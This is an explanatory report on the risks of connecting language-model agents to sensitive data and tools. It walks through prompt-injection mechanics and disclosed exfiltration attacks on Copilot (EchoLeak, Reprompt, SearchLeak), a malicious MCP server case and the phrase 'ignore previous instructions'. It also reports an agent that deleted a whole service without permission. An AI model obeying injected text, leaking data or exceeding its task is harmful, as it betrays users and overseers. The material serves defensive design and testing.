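# Connecting language models to sensitive data and tools in security, threat intelligence, defence and legal work

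## What the models are connected to, and why it is risky

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which fragment is likely to come next and adding it. Most people know these models as chatbots, but organisations also connect them to their own records and software so that a model can search a log, read a case file, send an email or disable an account. Security teams, analysts who track hacking groups, armed forces and law firms have all begun to do this, largely because their staff have more text than they can read, some of it from people who want to mislead the reader.

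### Four ordinary tasks

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems and responds to alerts. Triage is the team's first decision on an alert, whether to close it or pass it to an analyst. Microsoft offers a system that makes this decision for emails that employees report as suspicious. Each report creates an alert, and the system starts automatically. According to Microsoft, it has permission to read the email's content and metadata, read basic security data and manage alerts. It resolves the alert as a false positive if it classifies the email as harmless, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the email as malicious. It writes an explanation for each verdict, and analysts can correct a verdict and store the correction as a lesson for similar emails. Analysts investigate the incidents it leaves open, but they may never check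 the alerts it closes.

Threat intelligence is evidence-based reporting on attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. A sample request in Google's *Agentic User Guide* asks for a short executive brief on one hacking group over the last 90 days, covering who they are, whom they have targeted and what harm could follow. Google's *Agentic Platform* describes how the system plans the work, searches Google's threat database and the web, and compiles a report with links to its sources. Google says its searches include the dark web, where criminal forums operate behind anonymising software. Security Boulevard's *Google Unleashes Gemini AI to Scour Dark Web for Corporate Threats* (2026) reports that a related Google service sifts more than ten million dark web posts a day, with 98% accuracy claimed by Google from its own internal testing. Criminals write many of those posts. A similar product,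 described in Microsoft's *Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent (standalone experience)*, also reads data on weaknesses in the customer's own systems. It emails the finished briefing, which an attacker would find useful, to an address that the customer sets.

In a law firm, an associate might ask a model to compare the other side's draft of a supply agreement with the client's standard terms, list every departure and propose new wording. The model then reads a document the other side's lawyers wrote alongside the client's instructions and perhaps earlier deals from the firm's files. In the simplest arrangement it can only return comments, but with more connections it can edit, file or email the draft. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical procurement system with access to contracts, email and payments. In their scenario, an intruder uses the system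 to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

The military example comes from GenAI.mil, a platform that the US Department of Defense (now the Department of War) opened to its service members, civilians and contractors in December 2025. Arroyo (2025) reported that it may handle controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but is still restricted by the government. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced a feature that lets any of the department's three million personnel build a custom assistant without writing code. They built more than 103,000 assistants in under five weeks, an official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Popular ones draft after-action reports and staff estimates, which are formal documents setting out what an operation requires.

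*Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026), a briefing for defence engineers, describes a more connected system, which Olness labels a vision and not current practice. A staff member would ask whether a contractor's proposal meets a testing standard. The system would read the contractor's PDF, query live departmental data on that contractor's past failure rates, and combine the two in a risk report. It would work with the staff member's own permissions, so it could not query a dataset the staff member is not allowed to see.

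### Retrieval, tools, agents and the Model Context Protocol

A model works from patterns it absorbed in training and from a prompt, the text that other software gives it to continue. These emails, contracts and failure rates are not built into the model, so software has to add them to the prompt, usually through retrieval. It searches a document store for passages relevant to the question and copies the best matches into the prompt along with the question. The model can still misread those passages or fill a gap from training, so Olness overstates the case when he tells his audience that retrieval restricts the model to the uploaded documents. This is one reason to check the citations, as he also advises.

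A tool is any function that the model can call, such as a log search, an email sender or a command that disables an account. The model writes a structured request that names the tool and its inputs. Ordinary software, not the model, then runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. The permissions that matter are therefore those of the account that the software runs under.

An agent is a language model that chooses a series of steps and carries them out with tools, with little or no human input between steps. Microsoft's briefing product is an agent because it chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. This also means that one bad result can misdirect every later step.

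Developers once had to write separate code to connect each application to each system, so ten applications and fifty systems could need five hundred connectors. Two Anthropic employees, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, designed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to avoid this, and the company released it in November 2024. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) compares it to USB-C, a single plug that replaced several kinds of cable. Each application needs one client and each system needs one server, and any client can work with any server, so sixty connectors replace the five hundred. The law firm Reed Smith says the protocol lets AI tools retrieve documents, query databases and trigger actions in other software.

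Harvey AI, a product for lawyers, and Copilot are among the products that use the Model Context Protocol, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency. The protocol's maintainers put downloads of their main software kits at close to half a billion a month when they released its latest version in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, now looks after the standard, according to TFiR's *Model Context Protocol Goes Stateless for Enterprise AI*.

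In May, the NSA judged that adoption had outpaced security. The protocol makes authorisation optional, many implementations omit identity checks, and a server that a user has already approved can often change its behaviour without asking for approval again. The protocol's July version tightened the authorisation rules and put the name of the requested tool in the message header, where a gateway can allow or refuse it. These changes help control which requests get through, but they do not address what the returned text can do to the model that reads it.

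### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction. It is indirect when the text is in material that someone asks the model to process, so the attacker needs no access to the system. The phishing alert example shows the steps of such an attack.

A developer might instruct a model to decide whether a reported email is malicious and to resolve the alert if it is not. Software adds the email to that instruction and splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives these tokens as one sequence and predicts the tokens that follow, one at a time. Nothing in this calculation limits the model to following the developer's instructions, so it may also follow instructions written in the email.

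Suppose the email also contains a sentence, in white text on a white background, claiming that the security team sent the message as a staff exercise and that the alert should be resolved. The model calculates its output from that sentence along with the rest of its input. If the sentence makes a request to resolve the alert the more probable continuation, the model writes that request, and the surrounding software executes it with the agent's permissions, closing the alert about the attacker's own email.

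Developers can put markers around the email, and model makers can train a model to give less weight to commands between them. Both measures make the attack harder, and how often it succeeds depends on the model and its defences. But the markers are themselves tokens, and the model gives the commands less weight only because it has learned to, as no separate mechanism enforces this.

### SQL injection and the "inherently confusable deputy"

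Security specialists have met something similar before, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks that the resemblance misleads them. The argument, published on 8 December 2025, is the work of its technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. (The agency does not disclose most surnames, as The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* explains.)

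Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, such as "find the customer whose name is" followed by the input in quotation marks. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and then an extra condition that is always true, so the database returns every customer. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with a gap in it and the visitor's input separately, as a value, so the database can only look up whatever the visitor types. SQL injection is nearly thirty years old. It peaked around 2010 and, after a decade of breaches and better defaults, is now rare on websites.

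The fix for SQL injection works because a database engine handles commands and values separately. David C argues that a language model makes no such distinction, because it only ever predicts the next token. Detecting injection attempts, labelling data as data and training models to favour instructions all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He expects that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection, and he fears a similar wave of breaches if developers build models into most applications without planning for this.

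In most places he writes that a remedy may never come, but in one he treats the risk as impossible to mitigate. The weaker claim is better supported, because his argument rests on how current models work and does not rule out a later design with a separate, enforced channel for instructions. The difference matters little to anyone who has to build with current models.

David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a system that can be tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. In conventional software, developers can fix this flaw, for instance by checking the requester's own authority before each action. A language model remains confusable, so the designer has to limit what it can do when an attack succeeds. The worst case to plan for is an attacker with direct access to every tool the model can call. David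 C therefore trusts limits written in ordinary code, which hold whatever the model outputs, more than filters for phrases like "ignore previous instructions", which an attacker can reword. If a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

He also passes on a rule, from an exchange between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's permissions should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. This would severely restrict alert triage. The sender of a phishing email has no right to close alerts, so an agent reading that email couldn't close them either, even though the SOC wants the agent for that purpose. According to The Record, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". A SOC can knowingly break the rule and accept the risk, or let the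 agent recommend a verdict and have a person close the alert.

### Error, manipulation and overreach

Such a system can also do harm without an attacker, because models sometimes make mistakes on their own. Google warns users of its threat intelligence platform that answers may be inaccurate and that they should double-check critical information. Olness worries less about invented text than about false correlation. A model with access to maintenance records might cite only correct figures and still blame a part's failures on a requirement in a military standard when the real cause was in the supply chain.

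An attacker can manipulate a model without writing to the user. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an assistant that also had access to a user's WhatsApp messages. The server's description of its tool contained an injected instruction, which led the assistant to expose the messages without notifying the user or getting approval. To avoid suspicion, the server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to the malicious one after its second use.

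An agent exceeds its task when it takes a step nobody asked for to reach the goal it was given. Breaking Defense recounts a Financial Times report about Kiro, an Amazon Web Services agent assigned to upgrade a software service. Kiro purportedly deleted the whole service to start afresh, without asking for human permission, causing a 13-hour outage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the hypothetical case of an agent that must maximise uptime and disables security updates because they force restarts.

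Testing needs to distinguish between an agent that makes a mistake, one that follows instructions hidden in its input, and one that oversteps its task. A large set of past alerts with known answers gives a fair estimate of how often an agent makes mistakes. It gives almost no idea of how the agent handles emails written to manipulate it, because past emails were mostly written for people. Both kinds of test may miss overreach if the test environment contains nothing worth deleting. The causes are also hard to tell apart after an incident, because a wrongly closed alert has the same label whether the model misjudged an honest record or followed a hidden instruction. Investigators need the model's full input, output and tool calls, which David C suggests logging. Tight permissions reduce the damage in all three cases.

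### What the four fields share

Any business that runs a language model on its documents can run into these failures, but they are more likely in security, threat intelligence, defence and legal work because hostile or interested parties write so much of the input. A shop's customer assistant may occasionally receive an attacker's message, whereas a phishing triage agent reads attackers' emails by design and a threat intelligence agent searches for their posts. A legal agent reviews contracts drafted by the other side in a negotiation, and a staff officer's agent assesses proposals written by contractors who want the work.

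Law or contract also protects much of the data. Lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, and GenAI.mil forbids classified, personal and health information. Google asks users of its threat intelligence platform not to submit personal or sensitive information, which is hard for an analyst to follow while investigating a real intrusion. Rules about single documents also miss the risk of combining them. Olness warns that a model that cross-references unclassified requirements with unclassified deployment data can produce a classified picture, so the combined answer may be unsafe to hold even when reading each source is permitted.

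Finally, people act on the models' output. A closed alert can end an inquiry, a threat brief influences what executives pay to defend, contract wording binds the client, and a staff estimate informs the decision on what an operation needs. The usual safeguard is a human reviewer, and the Pentagon expects its staff to review every draft before they submit it. Thorough review uses up part of the time the model saved, and a reviewer who reads only the draft cannot see what the model left out.

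## Listing what a model can read, who writes it and where data can leave

Before approving one of these systems, someone has to find out what it can reach. The simplest record is a table with one row per connection. Each row lists the source of the text, who can write to that source, how sensitive its contents are, which actions the model can take there, and which outbound channels (routes by which data can leave the organisation) the connection opens.

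### Filling in the inventory

The entry for writers needs the most care, because the owner of a source is often not the only person who can add text to it. Anyone who knows a company email address can put text in that mailbox. The logs a company's web server creates include text that visitors' software sent. A law firm's archive contains contracts that opposing lawyers drafted years ago.

Sensitivity should reflect the most confidential item the model could retrieve. It should also account for what items reveal in combination, since Olness warns that unclassified records can together disclose classified information.

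It helps to list the actions the connected account can take and the actions the task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions its holder is authorised to take. Any action that the account allows and the task doesn't need is a candidate for removal.

Web requests and images are easier to miss than email as ways for data to leave. Even a request that only fetches a page sends the page's address to the server, and that address can contain a client's name or a password. A browser makes the same kind of request when it displays an image from another site, even if the user clicks nothing.

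Some rows are easy to forget because people don't usually think of them as data sources. They include the box where the user types a question, the descriptions that come with each tool, and any notes the system saves in one session and reads in the next.

### The lethal trifecta

Anyone can check such a table for the three things that Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. When a model has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the model look up the private data and send it out. A single connection can provide all three. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read public bug reports that an attacker had filed, open private code and publish changes containing that code.

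Willison lists seventeen examples in commercial products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. He says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel. But a vendor can't do this for customers who mix tools from several suppliers, so he advises them to avoid the combination altogether.

The trifecta shows whether a leak is possible, and counting paths shows which connections to cut. A path runs from a source that an attacker can write to, through the model, to an outbound channel. Within one session, any such source can pair with any channel, so the number of paths is the number of these sources times the number of channels. Three sources and two channels give six paths, and removing one channel leaves three. That doesn't halve the risk, because an attacker needs only one path. Only a count of zero from a complete table rules out this kind of leak.

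A filter that detects injection attempts leaves the path in place. Willison considers a product that stops 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security, since attackers can keep trying. Willison (2025) reports in *New prompt injection papers* that a team including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked twelve published defences, adapting their attempts to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

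### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails, files and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but outsiders can give it text to read by emailing them. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs exploited this in an attack they called EchoLeak, which became public in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft Copilot that began with one long email to an employee. The email repeated the same instructions under many headings, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, so that Copilot was likely to retrieve part of it when the employee asked about any of these subjects. The researchers addressed the instructions to the employee and never mentioned AI, which got the email past Microsoft's injection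 filter. The instructions were to put the most sensitive item available in a web address. Once Copilot's answer included an image with that address, the employee's browser would try to load the image and send that item with the request.

The attack got past two more defences. Copilot removed links to outside sites but missed those in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Teams service that would fetch any address given to it. That service passed the secret to the attacker's server.

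The researchers describe EchoLeak as "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open a link or an attachment, but the employee still has to ask Copilot a question that brings up the email. The attack could then take anything in the prompt, including the chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved.

Aim Labs demonstrated the attack and knew of no affected customers. In its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft scores the flaw 9.3 out of 10, says it has fully mitigated the flaw and marks it as not exploited. An academic case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), also records no use by real attackers in its timeline. Aim Labs knew of no setting that customers could have used to prevent the attack. Willison (2025) says the researchers reported the flaw in January, about five months before the disclosure. An inventory would have shown that the product combined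 outsiders' emails, internal files and a browser that loads images, though it would not have revealed the faulty link filter.

### Reprompt and SearchLeak

*Reprompt* (2026), by the security company Varonis, showed that an attacker could also write in the user's own question box. A link to Copilot can include a question, which Copilot processes as soon as the page opens, as though the user had typed it. The attack targeted Copilot Personal, the consumer version, and needed one click on such a link.

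The link contained an instruction for Copilot to fetch a page from the attacker's server, with the user's name in the address. A safeguard removed sensitive text from the first request but not from a second, so the researchers had Copilot make every request twice. Each page the server returned contained the next instruction, such as sending the user's location or a summary of the last conversation. Web access therefore belonged in two columns of the inventory, as a source the attacker could write to and as an outbound channel.

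Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*, reported the disclosure on 14 January, after Microsoft had patched the flaw. Varonis demonstrated the attack and described no real victims. It said that business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected, but five months later it found that the same kind of link also worked on them.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes this second attack, on the search feature of the business version. When a victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own site, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email in the address of an image. Microsoft's software converted such images to harmless text only after Copilot had finished its answer, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The browser's list of approved sites included Bing, whose image search fetches any address it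 receives, so Bing's servers delivered the email title to the attacker.

The prompt that Varonis published extracts only a title, but that is enough to expose a login code if the title contains one. Varonis also lists salary data and acquisition plans among the possible losses, which it infers from what the user can open. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and gave it the identifier CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June. Microsoft has since fixed it. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes the attack as a research demonstration, with no reports of active exploitation.

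EchoLeak and SearchLeak both sent data out through an approved Microsoft address that fetched other addresses on request, so an inventory entry such as "approved sites only" is too vague. Varonis recommends checking every approved site for this behaviour. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another one-click flaw in Copilot Personal, which the company disclosed in August. The United Nations University (UNU) says this flaw reached connected Gmail, Google Drive and calendar accounts before Microsoft patched it.

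### The Vercel and Context.ai breach

A real attacker breached Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, without needing to trick a model. An employee had used a Vercel work account to sign up for an AI office product from another company, Context.ai. Such products get access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise an application without giving it a password. The application keeps a token that gives it access to the parts of the account the user has agreed to share.

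In March 2026 an intruder broke into Context.ai's cloud systems and probably took some of these tokens. Context.ai's *Security Update* says the intruder appears to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, the company's email and document system. It also says the employee had granted "Allow All" permissions, and that Vercel's settings appear to have let these apply to the company's workspace. In a statement quoted in Guardz's *Vercel Data Breach Driven by OAuth Compromise*, Vercel says the attacker took over the employee's account and from there reached some of its environments and the settings that it had not marked as sensitive.

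Each company emphasizes the other's part in the breach, and the detail about "Allow All" comes from Context.ai. Both agree that the attacker reached the employee's account through Context.ai, and Trend Micro's timeline marks that step as confirmed. The extent of the theft is less certain. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a seller claimed responsibility and asked $2 million for the data, but Trend Micro lists the alleged sale as unverified. According to TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach*, Vercel later found a small number of additional compromised accounts, as well as some breached customer accounts that appeared unrelated to the incident.

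Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so an inventory based on its purchasing records would have missed the connection. The inventory has to include applications that employees authorise themselves, which an administrator can find in the workspace's settings. It also has to record who holds each token, because a supplier that stores one can lose it.

### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only the theft of data, as Willison acknowledges. An attacker who gets an agent to close an alert or approve a payment has stolen nothing, so the test doesn't detect the danger. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these cases by adding changes of state, meaning changes to anything outside the conversation, such as an alert's status. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should do no more than two of these things in a session:

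- process untrustworthy inputs
- have access to sensitive systems or private data
- change state or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the designer should provide some other reliable check. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that reads a spam message with instructions to forward the whole inbox. The designer can let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from real data, or have a person check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. An agent can also change which of the three it has during a session. For example, it might search the web, then permanently lose outbound access before it opens internal files.

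The idea came partly from the Chromium browser project, which has had a similar rule for its own code since 2019 (Willison, 2025). Chromium programmers can often comply by using a safer programming language, without changing what the feature does. Agent designers usually have to give up a function or add a human approval, so the rule is harder for them to follow.

The Rule of Two also depends on how the designer classifies each connection. For example, an agent might read public reports about malicious websites and add their addresses to a company's blocklist. A false report could make it block a supplier the company relies on, yet the agent breaks the rule only if the blocklist counts as a sensitive system. Willison prefers the rule to his own test, but he urges caution whenever untrusted input can trigger a change of state, a pair the rule permits on its own. Applying the rule to a single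 session can also mislead, because a note saved in one session can bring an attacker's text into the next.

Meta says that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions or a user who approves requests without reading them. The rule also does not cover false answers, which Meta places among the less serious results of prompt injection. A false answer may matter less in a travel assistant, but in threat intelligence it can be all that an attacker wants. If a hacking group plants a forum post that leads a model to blame a rival group, the resulting brief can mislead executives even if no data leaves and no system changes. The inventory should therefore also record which decisions people base on the model's answers.

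### A SOC assistant

A hypothetical SOC assistant triages reported emails, searches the team's log database and looks up threats on the web. It can close alerts and disable accounts. The team has turned off links that prefill questions in the chat window, so only analysts can write there.

| Connection | Who can write to it | Sensitivity | Actions | Outbound channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported emails | Anyone who can email staff | High: private correspondence | Read, close the alert | None |
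| Log database | The organisation's systems, with text from outside visitors | High: usernames and internal addresses | Search | None |
| Web pages about threats | Anyone who can publish a page | Low | Fetch a page | The address requested |
| Staff directory | IT department | High: roles and permissions | Look up, disable an account | None |
| Chat window | Analysts | High: details of the investigation | Display an answer | Images and links to outside sites |

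An attacker can write to the emails, the logs and the web pages. Data can leave through page requests or through images and links in the chat window. These three sources and two channels make six paths. If the team blocks outside images and links, three paths remain, one from each source through page requests. If it removes web access instead, two remain, because it loses web pages as a source and page requests as a channel. Doing both leaves no paths, but analysts then have to look up threats elsewhere.

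Even with no outbound channel, the emails and logs could each contain instructions to close an alert or disable an account, which makes four paths to a harmful action. The assistant now passes Willison's test but fails Meta's Rule of Two, because it reads outsiders' text, has access to sensitive systems and changes their state. The team could satisfy the Rule of Two by requiring an analyst to confirm each action, but an injected email can still make the assistant describe an attack as harmless. An analyst who reads only that description will probably agree to close the alert.

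### A contract-review assistant

The second example is a law firm's assistant, which compares the other side's draft with the client's terms, suggests changes and emails colleagues.

| Connection | Who can write to it | Sensitivity | Actions | Outbound channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other side's draft | Opposing lawyers and their client | Medium: both sides already have it | Read, edit, comment | The marked-up draft that goes back to them |
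| Mailbox for the deal | Anyone who can email the team | High: the client's instructions | Read, send | Email |
| Archive of earlier deals | The firm, with text by past opponents | High: other clients' terms | Search | None |
| Client's standard terms | The client and the firm | High: acceptable compromises | Read | None |
| Chat window | The firm's lawyers | High: legal advice | Display an answer | Images and links to outside sites |

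The draft, the mailbox and the archive all contain text written by outsiders. Combining these three sources with three outbound channels gives nine paths. If the firm stops the assistant from sending email, six remain, and blocking outside images and links leaves three. The last three all go out through the marked-up draft, which the firm can't remove because the other side needs to receive it.

An injected instruction could make the assistant put the client's lowest acceptable price in a comment or in white text that nobody notices. A lawyer should therefore check the file before sending it, using comparison software that shows every change, including hidden text. The firm can also disconnect the archive for this task. That removes one more path and keeps other clients' terms out of the session, but the assistant then can't suggest wording from earlier deals.

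The other side may want to hide a change to the contract rather than steal data. Its draft could contain a hidden instruction to leave that change out of the comparison, such as a lower limit on the damages it would have to pay. If the assistant followed it, the client could sign the contract without knowing about the change, even if the firm had closed every outbound channel and allowed the assistant only to show its comments to a lawyer. The assistant would pass both tests, and the lawyer would find the omission only by comparing the contracts without relying on the assistant's list.

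## Accuracy of automated alert triage

An agent can close a real alert by mistake even when attackers have no way to manipulate it. Researchers have used recorded and simulated attacks to measure how often this happens, in tests where the logs contained no instructions planted to mislead the model.

### What each mistake costs

If automated triage dismisses an alert about a real attack, the intruder can keep their access, steal data or move on to other machines. Escalating a harmless alert takes up only a little of an analyst's time, but a team with thousands of them to check will look at each less closely and may dismiss a real attack itself.

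The miss rate is the share of real attacks that a system wrongly dismisses. It means little without the number of wrong escalations, because a system that escalated every alert would miss nothing and save no work. In *SIR-Bench*, a test of Amazon Web Services' own agent, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) combine the two measures in a single score. The score weights detecting attacks nine times as heavily as rejecting false alarms. They argue that a wrong escalation usually reflects caution about ambiguous evidence, while a wrong dismissal more likely means the agent failed to find or understand the evidence.

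### ALERT-BENCH

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed test of triage. The researchers replayed four days of recorded logs through a SIEM, the database and search system a SOC uses to collect logs and raise alerts. In the logs, an attacker scans a web server for hidden directories and weaknesses, scans other services, and gains administrator permissions on a machine. The paper's benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, uses 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 belong to the attack and 1,022 are benign.

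The agent receives only one alert. It can search the SIEM for related alerts, follow a username or an address through the records, and look for unusual patterns before deciding whether to escalate or dismiss the alert. The researchers tried five common ways of organising this work, all with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

| Method | How the model works | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
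| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its decision | 51.1% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after seeing the last result | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then answers its own checking questions | 70.2% |

The simplest method missed the fewest attacks, while Chain-of-Verification missed the most, despite processing more than six times as much text per alert. The five methods also missed different alerts, and 199 of the 225 were caught by at least one of them. The same model with the same tools could therefore find most of the evidence.

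### Why the agents closed real alerts

Tsegai and colleagues examined the records of all 6,235 investigations and found three patterns behind the misses.

Agents often treated an empty search as proof that nothing had happened, though a search can also come back empty because the agent chose the wrong machine, time or search term. When none of its searches returned a record, ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. On benign alerts, an empty search made almost no difference to any method's decisions. This is a correlation, and some alerts may be hard both to search for and to judge. Only 211 of the 602 misses came from investigations that found no records, so this pattern leaves most misses unexplained.

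Asking the model to review its own decisions made it less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In most of the changes under Self-Refine, the model had found no new record and was only reinterpreting what it had already read. Self-Refine also raised false escalations from 8 to 65, which wastes analysts' time. Chain-of-Verification reduced the number of attack alerts the model caught from 121 to 67, which is worse for a SOC.

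The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though nobody may check a dismissed alert afterwards. The average number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most 25%, and with four of the five methods, fewer searches succeeded before a dismissal than before an escalation. This may be because attacks leave more related records to find, but none of the methods required the agent to search further before closing an alert.

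### AIDA

The researchers designed a system called AIDA to correct these faults. It divides the work among three roles played by a language model and one played by ordinary software:

- The Strategist decides what to search for and proposes a verdict, citing the records that support it.
- The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches and keeps every result in a log that all the roles share.
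- The Adversary sees the proposed verdict and the records, without the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and missing evidence.
- The Judge decides, or names the missing evidence and orders another round of searches.

The Judge may dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence of a harmless cause or the investigation is complete enough to justify closing it. In one example, a user logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist called this an attack because the logins were so close together. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed attempts or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert as benign.

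With GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the 18.0% that were attacks, and only 12 of these escalations were false. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents to process, compared with under 2 cents for Direct-Prompt.

The debate between the roles contributed less to this result than the design suggests. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly dismissing an alert that the Strategist had wrongly escalated. Adding the other two roles therefore reduced false escalations from 43 to 12 but left the Strategist's 3.1% miss rate unchanged. In a separate comparison on 300 of the alerts, the Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system and processed less than a fifth of the text.

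Much of the improvement may come from the Strategist's instructions. They tell the model that a missed attack is far worse than a false escalation, that a scan may leave no trace beyond the alert, and that finding nothing in a search is not evidence that the activity is harmless. The researchers adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. They did not test how much of the gain comes from this wording rather than the rest of the design. A SOC could try similar wording in a simpler agent before adopting the three-role design.

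### Two detection rules would have done better

ALERT-BENCH is also easier than its size suggests. Two detection rules, which respond to a web server's error messages, raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and dismissing the rest would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, while AIDA caught 96.9% with 12 false alarms.

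Nobody could have chosen this filter with confidence without knowing the answers, because broken links and faulty programs cause the same web errors on a live network. But the filter's success means that the test rarely required an agent to tell an attack from a harmless alert of the same kind. An agent could score almost perfectly by treating every web error as an attack, so the 3.1% miss rate is weak evidence that AIDA can make that distinction.

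Outside those two rules, AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts. Five is too few to estimate a rate, but they include the most serious step in the attack, in which the intruder had administrator permissions. AIDA missed one of the two alerts about that step. The miss rate gives that miss the same weight as a missed web scan, although public websites are scanned all the time and most scans come to nothing, while this intruder was already inside the system.

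The poor results of the five common methods are more convincing, because they missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts in a set where the type of alert was almost enough to identify an attack.

Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA, with the same settings, on a second set of 337 alerts from an attack that included password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. This is better evidence that the design works on other attacks, but the researchers do not break these alerts down by rule, so a simple filter might have matched AIDA's results here too. Buyers should ask vendors how their agent compares with such a filter on the same alerts.

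The choice of model matters as much as the design. On the 300-alert set, AIDA scored the same with GPT-4.1 as with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download. With Llama 3.1 8B it caught only 5 of 54 attack alerts. With Gemma4 31B it caught all 54 but also escalated 31 benign alerts. A SOC that changes the model inside its agent can't assume the old results still apply.

### Ten attacks in 10,000 alerts

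Attack alerts make up 18% of ALERT-BENCH, but they are much rarer in most SOCs. AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of 1,022 benign alerts, or about 1.2%. If a SOC received 10,000 alerts, of which 10 were real attacks, AIDA would wrongly escalate about 117 of the 9,990 benign alerts at that rate. It would miss 0.3 attacks on average, or about one attack in every three batches of this size.

Begimher and colleagues tested Amazon's agent on 794 simulated cases in cloud environments, which they created from 129 patterns found in real incidents. The agent missed 14 of 475 attacks and escalated 85 of 319 benign cases. In reporting these triage results, they do not name the agent's language model. To compare the systems, the table applies each one's error rates to the same 10,000 alerts.

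| System | Attacks missed out of 10 | False escalations | Share of escalations that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt with GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 10 | 38% |
| AIDA with GPT-4.1 | 0.3 | 117 | 8% |
| Amazon's agent | 0.3 | 2,660 | 0.4% |

AIDA's error rates are the same, but the share of its escalations that are real attacks falls from 95% in the benchmark to 8% in the SOC, because the SOC has 999 benign alerts for every attack. With 100 attacks among the 10,000 alerts, the share would be about 45%. Amazon's figure is probably too pessimistic for an ordinary SOC, because the researchers designed its benign cases to look suspicious. The figure for Direct-Prompt is uncertain, because its published scores imply only one false escalation in the whole benchmark.

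A SOC can estimate the extra analyst time needed to catch more attacks. In this example, AIDA would catch 3.7 more attacks than Direct-Prompt but add about 107 false escalations, or 29 for each extra attack. If an analyst needs 15 minutes for each false escalation, each extra attack caught would take just over seven hours of work. Most organisations would accept this for a serious intrusion, but perhaps not for another scan of a public website.

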